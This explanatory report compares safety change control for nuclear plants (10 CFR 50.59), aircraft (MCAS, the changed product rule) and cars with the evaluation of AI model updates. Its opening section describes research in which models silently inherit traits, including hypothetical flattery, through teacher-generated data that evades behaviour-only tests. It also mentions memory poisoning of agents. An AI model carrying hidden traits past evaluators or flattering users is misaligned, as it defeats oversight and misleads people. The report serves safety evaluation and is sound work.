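*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more concrete mechanism. A prompt about loving owls shifts the teacher's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text) in a particular direction, which slightly changes the digits it writes. The student learns a similar shift because it helps predict those digits, and the shift also makes the student favour owls. A different model represents owls in a different direction, so learning to predict the same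 digits need not make it favour owls.

To test this, Blank and colleagues reset the student's activations along the learned direction to their values before fine-tuning. This removed more than half of the trait's effect on the student's answers. For four animals, adding the teacher's shift directly to an untrained model did not produce the preference, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either.

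Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning would happen in ordinary training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of training a small adapter instead of all the weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. With one adapter size, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% under an empty prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

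Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to both limits. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a preference passed from teacher to student even when they trained all the weights. Weaker transfer also occurred between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes or architectures. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, and the median rise in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the corresponding figures were 19% and 0.8 points, though the largest rise was 61.1 points. So transfer doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much more frequent and usually much stronger with one.

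Vo and colleagues taught a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on numbers the first copy had generated. They continued for ten generations, training each fresh copy on numbers from the one before, and ran three such chains. The initial teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original Qwen never mentioned them in 300 attempts. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three initial teachers because a high share of their outputs passed the study's filter, so these rates may not be typical.

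When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. But a probe of their activations still showed a shift in the teachers' direction on every test question. An evaluator who looked only at the models' answers without the system prompt would have concluded that they had not inherited the preference.

Vo and colleagues needed the teachers to build the probe, so someone who received a tenth-generation model with no record of its ancestry could not have built it. Even knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire related traits, which a test for the teacher's own trait can miss.

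Most of these experiments used harmless preferences, small models and training data that came entirely from one teacher. They don't show how much of a trait would survive in the mixed data that a large developer uses. But the friendlier assistant is close to the strongest case, because version 4.2 is version 4.1 fine-tuned mostly on data that version 4.1 wrote. If the prompt asking for warmth also made version 4.1 more inclined to flatter, version 4.2 might learn some of that tendency even after a filter had removed every flattering sentence. The provenance record would give evaluators a reason to test for flattery. Cloud's team also suggested that safety evaluations may need to cover the origins of models and their training data.

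### Tools for checking a provenance record

A provenance record depends on the honesty and care of whoever fills it in, but several tools can check parts of it. The simplest is the hash, which identifies a file but gives no information about how the model behaves. Harmlessly rounding one number would change the hash completely, and so would training the model to help poisoners. A changed hash therefore means only that the old test results need another look.

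An AI bill of materials puts the record into a standard format that software can read. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts. Software companies already use it to track the components in their programs. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes SPDX and CycloneDX as widely adopted formats for ordinary software, but finds that existing standards do not capture the full complexity of AI systems.

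According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), the SPDX 3.0 format for bills of materials has fields for AI-specific information and CycloneDX covers AI components, but few organisations use them. People find the lists laborious to maintain, the tools are immature, and in one survey only about half of respondents were familiar with bills of materials for ordinary software. A bill of materials helps a customer find every product that contains a faulty dataset if the developer listed that dataset, but it does not prove that the list is true or complete.

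Cryptographic signing shows who vouched for a file. The developer computes a hash of the weights and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a hosting company alters the weights, the check fails. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the model is safe, that the developer described its training honestly, or that nobody has stolen the key.

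Signing is most useful for weights that people can download. A customer who uses a model through an API has no file to check and has to trust the provider to serve the signed one. For the customer to verify this, the provider would have to prove which file the server had loaded, for example with a report signed by the server's hardware.

Proof-of-training-data schemes let a verifier check what the developer did before signing. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with the code, the settings and the exact order of the data. The verifier then picks some segments of the training, repeats them from the saved checkpoints, and sees whether the results match the developer's.

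The strength of such a proof depends on how much of the training the verifier repeats. Suppose training has 100 segments and the developer secretly used extra data in one. A verifier who repeats ten segments at random has a 10% chance of choosing that one. If the developer cheated in five segments, the chance of choosing at least one rises to about 42%. Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training.

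The verifier also has to tolerate small mismatches, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and a careful cheat might hide within that tolerance. The developer has to let someone see its data and weights. These schemes are still research methods and not part of normal release practice. Even a perfect proof would show only which data produced the weights, not whether the data contained an inherited trait.

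When a model's weights are public, a statistical test can help show whether it was derived from another model, without the developer's cooperation. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay much closer to its parent's than to those of a model trained separately, so a tester can compare the similarity of the suspected pair with that of many unrelated pairs. If the two models were unrelated, the chance of their being more alike than all of 99 comparable unrelated pairs would be 1 in 100. For a model behind an API, the tester has to compare answers instead, which is weaker evidence because two unrelated models may have learned from the same text.

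These tests can also miss ancestry that passes through data. In Vo and colleagues' chains, every generation started as a fresh copy of Qwen, so a comparison of weights would identify Qwen as the parent of the tenth generation but miss the teacher with the owl preference and the nine models in between. A provenance record therefore needs to name the model that supplied the starting weights and any models that generated the training data.

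For some agents, the record would also have to continue after release. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that save memories, write reusable skills or revise their own workflows as they work. A note saved during one task can become an instruction in a later one without any change to the weights. Chen and colleagues found plenty of work on controlling what such agents store and retrieve, but little evidence on how to repair everything derived from a bad entry after it is found.

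## Which nuclear plant changes need prior approval under 10 CFR 50.59

US nuclear regulation has an unusually explicit test for deciding who must approve a proposed change. Under 10 CFR 50.59, which dates from 1962, the operator of a licensed reactor compares each change with the plant's safety analysis report. The operator needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change would alter the licence's operating limits or meet one of eight criteria.

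The industry's guide to the rule is the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), known as NEI 96-07. According to the guide, the operator's engineers should satisfy themselves that a change is safe before they apply the rule, which only sets the threshold for regulatory review. A safe change can therefore still need the NRC's approval.

### From proposal to decision

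An operator who wants to fit a new motor to an emergency cooling pump first checks whether 50.59 applies. Changes to security and emergency plans have their own rules, and so does maintenance. The NRC's guidance for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), suggests telling maintenance from a change by asking whether the plant will return to the same configuration afterwards. By this test, replacing a worn motor with an identical one is maintenance. A temporary alteration made for maintenance needs a 50.59 review only if the operator expects to leave it in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power.

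The operator also checks the technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the licence. If the new motor would require changing one of them, the operator needs a licence amendment and can skip the remaining questions.

Engineers next screen the change by asking whether the motor could adversely affect a design function, a job that the safety report relies on the equipment to do. If the report assumes that the pump reaches full flow in 10 seconds and the new motor takes 12, the effect is adverse and the change needs a full evaluation. An equivalent motor would not need one. Engineers must also do the evaluation if they cannot rule out an adverse effect.

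Some effects are indirect. For example, the new motor might give off more heat and shorten the life of a relay in the same room. The NRC warns that engineers who only search the safety report for keywords could miss such effects.

In the evaluation, engineers answer eight questions in writing. The NRC does not accept a checklist, and another reviewer should be able to follow the reasoning without consulting the writer. Engineers must consider each question separately, so they cannot offset a more frequent accident with a smaller release of radiation. They must also review changes separately unless the changes depend on each other. Otherwise, an operator could use a change that improves safety to avoid NRC review of one that reduces it.

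If the answer to any question is yes, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making the change. The NRC reviews the safety case and the environmental effects, and offers an opportunity for a hearing. If every answer is no, the operator can make the change without an amendment, but must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary within 24 months. The NRC (2020) explained in draft replies to public comments on its guidance that these changes involve no hearing or environmental review because the agency itself takes no action.

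In 2014 the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that operators did about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor per year, or roughly 49,000 screenings and evaluations nationally. The 24-month reports cover only the changes that operators evaluated, so the NRC receives no summary of those they screened out. Its inspectors check a sample every three years.

### The eight criteria

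The table lists the criteria in plain words, with the limits from the February 2000 final draft of NEI 96-07. The NRC accepted the November 2000 version in *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000).

| | A change needs prior approval if it would | What the operator may do without approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent | Raise the frequency by up to 10%, or leave it below one in a million per year |
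| 2 | Make a failure of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely | Up to double the calculated likelihood |
| 3 | More than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident in the report | Use up to 10% of the gap between the current dose and the legal limit, within the NRC's guideline for that accident |
| 4 | More than minimally increase the dose from an equipment failure | The same as for an accident |
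| 5 | Make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report | No numerical allowance |
| 6 | Make possible an equipment failure with a different result from any in the report | No numerical allowance |
| 7 | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | No numerical allowance |
| 8 | Depart from a method of analysis described in the report | Use a changed method if its results are conservative or essentially the same, or a different one that the NRC has approved for the intended application |

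The figures for frequency and likelihood apply when an operator has done a calculation. Engineers usually rely on judgement instead, and under the guide, an effect counts as negligible if it is too small or uncertain for them to conclude that anything has changed. Some changes, such as one that makes two backup systems less independent, exceed the second criterion even if no one has done a calculation.

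The allowance for equipment failures is meant for single components. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, doubling the chance that the whole emergency power system fails would probably increase the frequency of station blackouts by more than 10%. The change would then need approval under the first criterion.

The dose increase allowed without prior approval depends on how far the current dose is below the legal limit. In one of the guide's examples, a change would raise the thyroid dose to someone at the site boundary after a fuel handling accident from 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to 70. The legal limit is 300 rem, so the operator may add up to 10% of the remaining 250, or 25 rem. The increase is 20 rem and the new dose is below the NRC's guideline of 75, so the operator can go ahead. In another example, the dose would rise from 25 to 65 rem. This change needs prior approval,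 even though the final dose is lower than in the first example, because the increase of 40 rem exceeds the 27.5 allowed.

The 75 rem guideline also limits the combined effect of a series of small changes. The guide sets no such ceiling for the 10% allowance for accident frequency, except that the plant must still meet its other requirements. If an operator measured each 10% rise from the previous figure, eight rises would more than double the frequency.

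The eighth criterion concerns changes to the analysis rather than to the plant. If a revised method of calculation predicts a pressure in the reactor building further below its limit, the plant is no safer, but the operator appears to have more room for later changes. The NRC therefore calls a revised method conservative if it predicts a result closer to the limit.

### Why the NRC replaced the older test

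Until the NRC revised the rule in 1999, an operator needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the NRC's notice of the new rule, quotes the old wording. A change involved such a question if the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment failure "may be increased", if a new type of either might become possible, or if the change reduced a margin of safety that supported the licence's operating limits.

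Read literally, "may be increased" covers even a tiny or merely possible increase. The industry had published a guide in 1989, and many operators used it. NRC staff thought the guide's procedure was generally sound but would not endorse the guide, partly because its treatment of such increases did not match the rule. In a paper to the agency's commissioners, the NRC (1997) attributed the disagreements to unclear wording.

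The Nuclear Energy Institute thought the old rule controlled changes effectively but cost too much. Operators applied for amendments for changes with little or no effect on the plant, and withdrew some beneficial changes when they found these would need an amendment. The term "unreviewed safety question" also caused confusion, because it suggested that a change needing review was unsafe. The NRC dropped the term, allowed minimal increases and defined what counted as a change.

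Some commenters on the proposal thought a new rule was unnecessary and wanted the NRC to endorse the industry's guide instead. The NRC kept the safety report as the reference point for every question, so the new test still depends on how well that report describes the plant and its possible accidents.

### Software and common-cause failure

Software makes several of the criteria harder to apply. Plants rely on duplicate equipment, and safety reports often assume that the duplicates fail independently. Suppose two emergency pumps have separate controllers, and each controller fails once in 1,000 attempts to start its pump. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail to start about once in a million attempts. But if the operator installs the same software in both controllers, a single defect can keep both pumps from starting. If that defect appears once in 10,000 attempts, the plant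 loses both pumps about a hundred times as often as before.

This is a common-cause failure. Although NEI (2021), the same industry institute, expects digital equipment to make components more reliable, nobody can estimate the chance of an undiscovered software defect the way they estimate how often a relay wears out. Operators therefore use NRC guidance to write a "qualitative assessment", case by case, of whether such a failure is sufficiently unlikely. An NRC notice reports that inspectors found inconsistencies in how operators carried out and documented the engineering behind digital changes made without prior approval.

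The sixth criterion caused a dispute in 2019 and 2020. If the safety report considered only one pump failing at a time, both failing together might be a "different result". The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted engineers to compare results only with the report's safety analyses, and argued that operators would otherwise apply the rule unevenly again. NRC staff answered that the rule refers to the whole report.

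The staff also rejected the argument that a result cannot be different if there is no earlier analysis to compare it with. That argument would have let operators who had done less analysis change more without approval. The institute revised its guidance in May 2020, and the staff then withdrew their objection.

An anonymous commenter wanted the NRC to wait for the findings on the Boeing 737 crashes, and objected to trusting plants to calculate the consequences of their own automation. The NRC replied that the aviation process in question dealt with new approvals, and that NRC inspectors check how operators use 50.59. It added that it had not intended its guidance on qualitative assessments to cover replacing the systems that shut a reactor down or start its emergency equipment.

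AI services can also have common-cause failures. Every user of the friendlier assistant relies on the same weights, so a fault introduced in fine-tuning can appear in all of their conversations. If the developer screens the assistant's answers with another copy of the model, both copies may miss the same harmful request.

### San Onofre

San Onofre, the California plant whose safety report updates the NRC mostly failed to review, shows how much the procedure relies on the operator's own evaluation. Each of its two reactors had two steam generators, heat exchangers in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of tubes and boils other water into steam. The tubes are also a barrier against radioactive release. By 2004 the generators were deteriorating, and the operator, Southern California Edison, planned to replace them for about $680 million.

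In June 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would make the replacement under 50.59. The new generators were as tall as the old ones, but each was 23.6 tons heavier and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. They also had newly designed bars to stop the tubes from vibrating. Edison's engineers evaluated the change and concluded that it needed no amendment. This was the usual route. The NRC Office of the Inspector General counted 53 plants that had replaced their steam generators under 50.59 since 1989 and only 6 that had first obtained an amendment.

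In 2009, NRC inspectors examined the evaluation for one reactor, Unit 2, as one of 35 items in a routine inspection, and accepted Edison's conclusion. Edison finished installing the new generators in Unit 2 in April 2010 and in Unit 3 in February 2011. On 31 January 2012, operators shut down Unit 3 because a tube was leaking. Inspections then showed that tubes had been rubbing against each other and against their supports. Eight tubes failed pressure tests, so they could have failed in some accidents. Unit 2, already shut for refuelling, also had unexpected wear. Neither reactor restarted, and on 7 June 2013 Edison announced that both would close.

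After the closure, NRC specialists reread the evaluation that the inspectors had accepted. They thought Edison had given too little support for some conclusions and had left some changes of analysis method off the list for screening. The NRC could no longer answer some of their questions from the information it had. The inspector who had reviewed the evaluation said he had followed the guidance but, in hindsight, might have probed further. One senior manager defended the inspection because its purpose was to check whether operators applied 50.59 correctly, not to find design flaws.

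A special team sent after the leak had also questioned two changes of method. The NRC later decided that neither had needed an amendment, because it had approved the methods for "similar" applications at other plants. The Inspector General pointed out that the rule requires approval for the "intended" application. The NRC still recorded a minor violation because Edison's written evaluation had not given a correct reason for proceeding without an amendment.

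NRC officials never agreed on whether the replacement as a whole had needed a license amendment. The leader of the special team and the deputy head of the regional office thought it had not, based on what the NRC had reviewed, but both acknowledged that the sampling could have missed something. The acting director of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell, because Edison's screening and evaluation might have had gaps. The previous deputy head of the regional office believed Edison should have applied for an amendment. He thought the design was fundamentally flawed and said the NRC would not have approved it.

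He was judging with hindsight, and the NRC's final finding against Edison was under a different requirement, for not adequately verifying how fluid flow would make the tubes vibrate. An amendment would have given NRC specialists a chance to notice this before installation. Better answers to the eight questions might not have revealed it, because engineers who expect the tubes to hold still can honestly answer no to all of them.

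### The 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed two changes that would loosen 50.59. Both would be optional for operators. They are part of a much larger package, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

The first would let operators use whole-plant risk figures to show that an increase is minimal under the first two criteria, which cover accident frequency and equipment failure. Engineers would calculate how much the plant change would alter the expected frequency of accidents that damage the reactor's fuel (core damage frequency) and of large early releases of radioactive material. They would need a risk model that covers the change and has already been accepted by the NRC for another use. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and the plant's layers of protection. The other six criteria would still apply.

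Using whole-plant figures could lead to a different answer from the present guide. Suppose a change doubles the frequency of one type of accident from once to twice in 1,000 years, and the plant's safety systems fail to prevent core damage in one such accident in 100,000. The accident's contribution to core damage would rise from one in 100 million per year to two in 100 million. If the plant's total core damage frequency is one in 100,000 per year, it would rise by only 0.1%. The operator would need approval under NEI 96-07's limit of 10% for each accident, but might not need it under the proposal.

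The second change concerns methods of analysis. An operator could set up a programme for testing its computer models against data and estimating their uncertainty. If the NRC approved the programme for a particular method, the operator could later change that method without prior approval, as long as the new version met the programme's criteria. The NRC would approve the process for checking models instead of each model, much as the FDA authorises a plan for later changes in a PCCP.

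The NRC argues that the present rule discourages better analysis, because an operator may need an amendment just to use a more accurate model. It expects new reactor designs to benefit most, since their operators will collect operating data and want to update their models. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the package would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

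The NRC's earlier reasoning counts against the proposal on methods. In 1999 the agency restricted changes of method to keep oversight of the safety margins behind its licensing decisions. Its staff had found in 1997 that operators could not justify a change by comparing results from two different methods, and had to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method. At San Onofre, NRC inspectors missed the changes of method, among other items. Prior approval of a programme answers part of this objection, but inspectors would still have to check whether the operator had followed it.

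Whole-plant risk figures have a weakness too, because they depend on the model used to calculate them. If engineers cannot estimate the chance that a software defect will disable two pumps at once, a precise figure for core damage may leave out much of the risk. The anonymous commenter's objection to letting plants calculate the consequences of their own changes would also apply.

The proposal was not yet final in late October 2026. Nieh had said in July that he hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. In October the NRC finalised a separate rule on using test data from government reactor projects. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the president's 2025 order to reform the agency.

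### The eight questions applied to an AI update

AI developers don't have to follow 50.59, but its questions are useful for checking the friendlier assistant. Version 4.2 has newly fine-tuned weights, a new system prompt and a tool for running code. Refusing dangerous requests is one of the assistant's design functions. The developer can't rule out an effect on refusals from any of these changes, so all of them would need a full evaluation.

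| | Question for version 4.2 | Can the developer answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will a known harm, such as help with making a poison, become more frequent? | Partly, by repeating the refusal test on the new stack |
| 2 | Will a safeguard, such as a classifier, fail more often? | Yes, if the developer measured its failure rate before |
| 3 | Will a known harm do more damage when it happens? | Only by judgement, because there is no agreed unit or limit |
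| 4 | Will a failed safeguard lead to more damage? | Only by judgement, for the same reason |
| 5 | Could the update cause a type of harm that nobody has analysed? | No, without a list of the harms already analysed |
| 6 | Could a safeguard fail with a result that nobody has analysed? | No, without a list of safeguards and the results of their failures |
| 7 | Will the update break or alter a limit set for a safeguard? | Yes, if the developer has set one |
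| 8 | Has the developer changed the way it tests the model? | Yes, if it recorded the old method |

The first question has a close counterpart, but the old test is too small to answer it to the nuclear standard. Version 4.1 failed to refuse 2 of 100 dangerous requests. If version 4.2 failed to refuse 3, the failure rate would be 50% higher, but the one extra failure could easily be chance. A test this small therefore cannot detect a rise of 10%. The frequency of harm also depends on how often people make such requests and what they do with the answers, which the test doesn't measure.

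Questions about consequences are harder to answer for an AI assistant. In 50.59, "consequences" means radiation dose, so engineers can compare the dose before and after a change with a legal limit. No similar unit covers both a poisoning and a stolen password. The developer can still see that the code tool makes some failures worse, because an assistant that wrongly agrees to help with an attack could now run the program as well as write it. The developer could sort such harms into broad classes of severity, but could not calculate 10% of the remaining margin.

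The eighth question applies almost unchanged to AI model updates. Suppose people judged version 4.1's answers, but the developer uses another AI model to judge version 4.2's. If the score improves, the reason may be that the AI judge is more lenient. Under the NRC staff's 1997 principle, the developer would have to test both versions with the same valid method.

To answer the fifth and sixth questions, which are about whether something is new, the developer must compare the update with an earlier analysis. A nuclear safety report describes accidents, the equipment that should stop them and what happens if that equipment fails. The assistant's published evaluation is a set of test scores, including a refusal rate for poison requests. It does not list the ways the assistant could cause harm or the safeguard that should prevent each one. The developer could call every harm outside the tests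 new, but then almost any update would need approval, as under a literal reading of the old nuclear rule. Or it could say that nothing is new because there is no list to compare with, which is the argument that NRC staff rejected.

Such a list would be harder to write for a general-purpose assistant than for a reactor, because people use the assistant for so many things. But even an incomplete list would help with this update. If the records showed that version 4.1 could harm people only through what it wrote, the developer could see that the code tool makes a different type of accident possible, such as deleting a user's files. The effect of the friendlier tone would be less obvious. The developer would have to know whether its earlier analysis had considered users who follow bad advice because the assistant flatters them.

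## How a modified aircraft or car is approved again

Reactor operators can make most changes without asking the NRC, but aircraft makers need approval of some kind for every change to a certified design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a type certificate for the design of each aircraft model. A maker who changes the design has to work out how much scrutiny the change needs, which edition of the safety rules applies, and which tests to repeat.

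### Minor changes, major changes and new certificates

US rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. Moving a coat hook would be a minor change and fitting a more powerful engine a major one.

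For a minor change, the maker can use an approval method that the FAA has already accepted and send in the data later. For a major change, the maker must give the FAA supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety requirements, and certify that it has complied.

The largest changes need a new type certificate. eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires one when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that compliance must be investigated for substantially the whole product.

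Airliner safety rules have become stricter over the years, so the FAA must also decide which edition a modified aircraft has to meet. It does this under 14 CFR 21.101, the changed product rule. Suppose a maker fits new engines to an airliner certified in 1990. The engines and every area they affect must normally meet the rules in force when the maker applies for the change. The maker can use an older edition in three cases:

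- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the area in question, such as the galley.
- The change affects the area, but meeting the current rule there would add little to safety or be impractical.

Even then, the maker can't go back further than the edition in the existing type certificate.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind its certification. The FAA also considers earlier design changes, which makes it harder to avoid the current rules by splitting a large change into small ones. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency adopted the rule in 2000 because small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original products. But the maker has to evaluate only the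 change and its effects, not certify the whole aircraft again.

AI developers have a similar choice when safety tests improve between releases. If the developer of the friendlier assistant followed the aviation rule, version 4.2 would normally have to pass the current tests for everything the update affects, even if version 4.1 had passed easier tests.

### Choosing which software tests to repeat

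Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. At the higher levels, engineers link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

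Partitioning limits how far a fault can spread between programs that share a computer. Each program has its own memory and its own slots of processor time, so a program that crashes can't overwrite another's data or use up the other's time. The software that enforces the partitions must meet the same assurance level as the most critical program on the computer.

In change impact analysis, engineers use these links and partitions to work out what else a change to a program can affect. Suppose an aircraft's fuel computer warns the crew as soon as a tank holds less than 900 kg, but fuel sloshing in turbulence sets off false alarms. The maker therefore changes the requirement so that the warning sounds only after the reading has stayed below 900 kg for five seconds.

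The engineers change one requirement and one function, then look for everything that exchanges data with that function. They find that the maintenance log uses the warning signal to record when the fuel ran low. The log's code hasn't changed, but its times would now be five seconds late.

| Part of the software | Connection with the change | What happens to its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Low-fuel warning | New requirement and new code | Rewrite 3 tests and run all 12 |
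| Maintenance log | Uses the warning signal | Run all 8 again |
| Timing and memory checks for the fuel programs | The new timer uses both | Run all 4 again |
| Fuel display | Shares no data with the warning | Keep 20 results |
| Cabin lighting | Runs in a separate partition | Keep 60 results |

The engineers run 24 of the 104 tests and keep the results of the other 80. The log will fail its tests until someone corrects it, for example by making it read the fuel level directly.

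The old results still count because the display has the same code, inputs and hardware as before. If the engineers had also switched to a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, they could not have relied on those results, because the compiler might have altered every program. The method also depends on knowing which code carries out each requirement, and AI developers don't know which of a model's weights do so.

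### How MCAS grew on the Boeing 737 MAX

In June 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor led a flight-control function to push the nose down repeatedly.

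This function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined its approval in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review. They found that Boeing introduced MCAS mainly because the MAX might have failed the handling requirements at high speed without it. It was meant for tight turns that airline pilots would rarely make.

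During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall, so it extended MCAS to low speeds and unaccelerated flight. Because control surfaces have less effect at low speed, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The higher limit made safety depend much more on how quickly pilots reacted. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. At that rate, the original limit would have stopped the movement after about two seconds even if the pilot had done nothing, while the new limit let it continue for about nine seconds.

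The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The reviewers found no studies that supported it and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had corrected it. The FAA (2022) listed these repeated commands as a safety issue, along with MCAS's reliance on one sensor and how far it could move the stabiliser.

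### What Boeing did not reassess or pass on

Boeing did not update its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. It also did not assess MCAS under the rule on equipment that flight crews use, so nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it. To check that pilots could control the aircraft with the stabiliser in the wrong position, Boeing used three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, although MCAS could move the stabiliser at 0.27.

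The sensor, which measured the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), fell outside the analysis for another reason. Boeing had kept the sensors from the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. They were neither part of the change nor in an "area affected by the change", even though MCAS depended on them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that makers also examine "areas affecting a change". For the friendlier assistant, this would mean re-examining the model's ordinary coding mistakes before adding the tool that runs its code. A user might notice a mistake in code on the screen, but the tool could run the code before anyone had read it.

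Courthouse News reports that the FAA's flight-test staff had heard about the change, but that certification engineers and the people approving pilot training told the Transportation Department's Inspector General they were unaware of it. Boeing's documents on the MAX were often revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. MCAS also disappeared from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand it.

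Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of the 737's existing speed trim system that would activate only in limited conditions. According to the aviation news service AIN (2020), the FAA focused not on MCAS but on areas it considered high-risk, such as the larger engines and new spoiler controls. The Inspector General found, in a report quoted by The Columbian, that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes and that Boeing did not identify MCAS as one.

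The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated it to Boeing's own certification unit. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Delegation is common in aviation, and the reviewers did not think its extent alone made the aircraft unsafe, but they believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They had the benefit of hindsight, but FAA engineers could hardly have challenged a change they did not know about.

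The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. They found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or the crew. FAA staff had not doubted that the MAX could fly under an amended certificate. Their guidance on when to require a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes in software or the crew's role as substantial.

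### What the law changed afterwards

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. According to HSToday, the FAA had itself decided whether the design changes complied, instead of delegating this to Boeing, and had required a document on how the changes affected the speed trim system. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and does not keep repeating its commands.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner makers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. According to the FAA, this includes software that an aircraft needs in order to handle acceptably, and safety assessments of systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. A maker can no longer leave a system like MCAS out of its disclosures on the grounds that the system is a small modification.

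Work on the changed product rule itself, under Section 117 of the Act, has progressed more slowly. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), published in July, recommends that the FAA publish a standard method for finding the areas a change affects and checking that the list is complete. Manufacturers would repeat the search as the design developed. The addendum also recommends that the FAA decide whether an aircraft needs a new type certificate by comparing the finished product with a reference design, instead of considering only the proposed change.

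The committee also recommended that later revisions to the safety rules should not influence whether a change counts as significant. The FAA had not put these recommendations into the regulation by August 2026. Makers still had to examine only "the change and areas affected by the change", the wording that had left out the MAX's sensors.

### Software updates for cars

A carmaker can update the software in thousands of registered cars overnight. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, which entered into force in January 2021, regulators approve both the maker's process for updating software and the vehicle type. The process certificate must be renewed at least every three years, according to slides by the Italian engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021).

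Under the certified process, the maker records the software versions before and after each update and checks which vehicles can take it. The maker must also assess whether the update affects an approved system, adds a function the car lacked at approval, or affects safe driving in some other way. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The software company itemis points out that the maker also has to assess updates installed by cable in a workshop.

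A software identification number, called an RXSWIN, links a car's software to its type approval. UL, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which has its own UN regulation. The maker assigns one number to the steering software approved under that regulation and records the exact software versions it covers. An inspector can read the number from the car and check that its software matches the approval.

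The maker changes the number when an update leads to an extension of the approval or to a new approval, so it doesn't have to change with every update.

| Example update | What the maker does |
|---|---|
| Fixes a fault in the music player | Records that no approved system is affected |
| Tidies the steering code without changing its approved behaviour | Records the assessment and new version, and keeps the same number |
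| Makes lane-keeping steer more strongly than the approval allows | Obtains an extension before release, with new tests if needed, and changes the number |
| Changes the car so much that it is no longer the same vehicle type | Obtains a new approval |

An AI provider could assign a similar number to the deployed stack covered by each safety evaluation. It could keep the number after a harmless bug fix if it had recorded why the evaluation still applied, and change it when the model needed a new evaluation. This number would be more useful to customers than a version number that changed with every correction.

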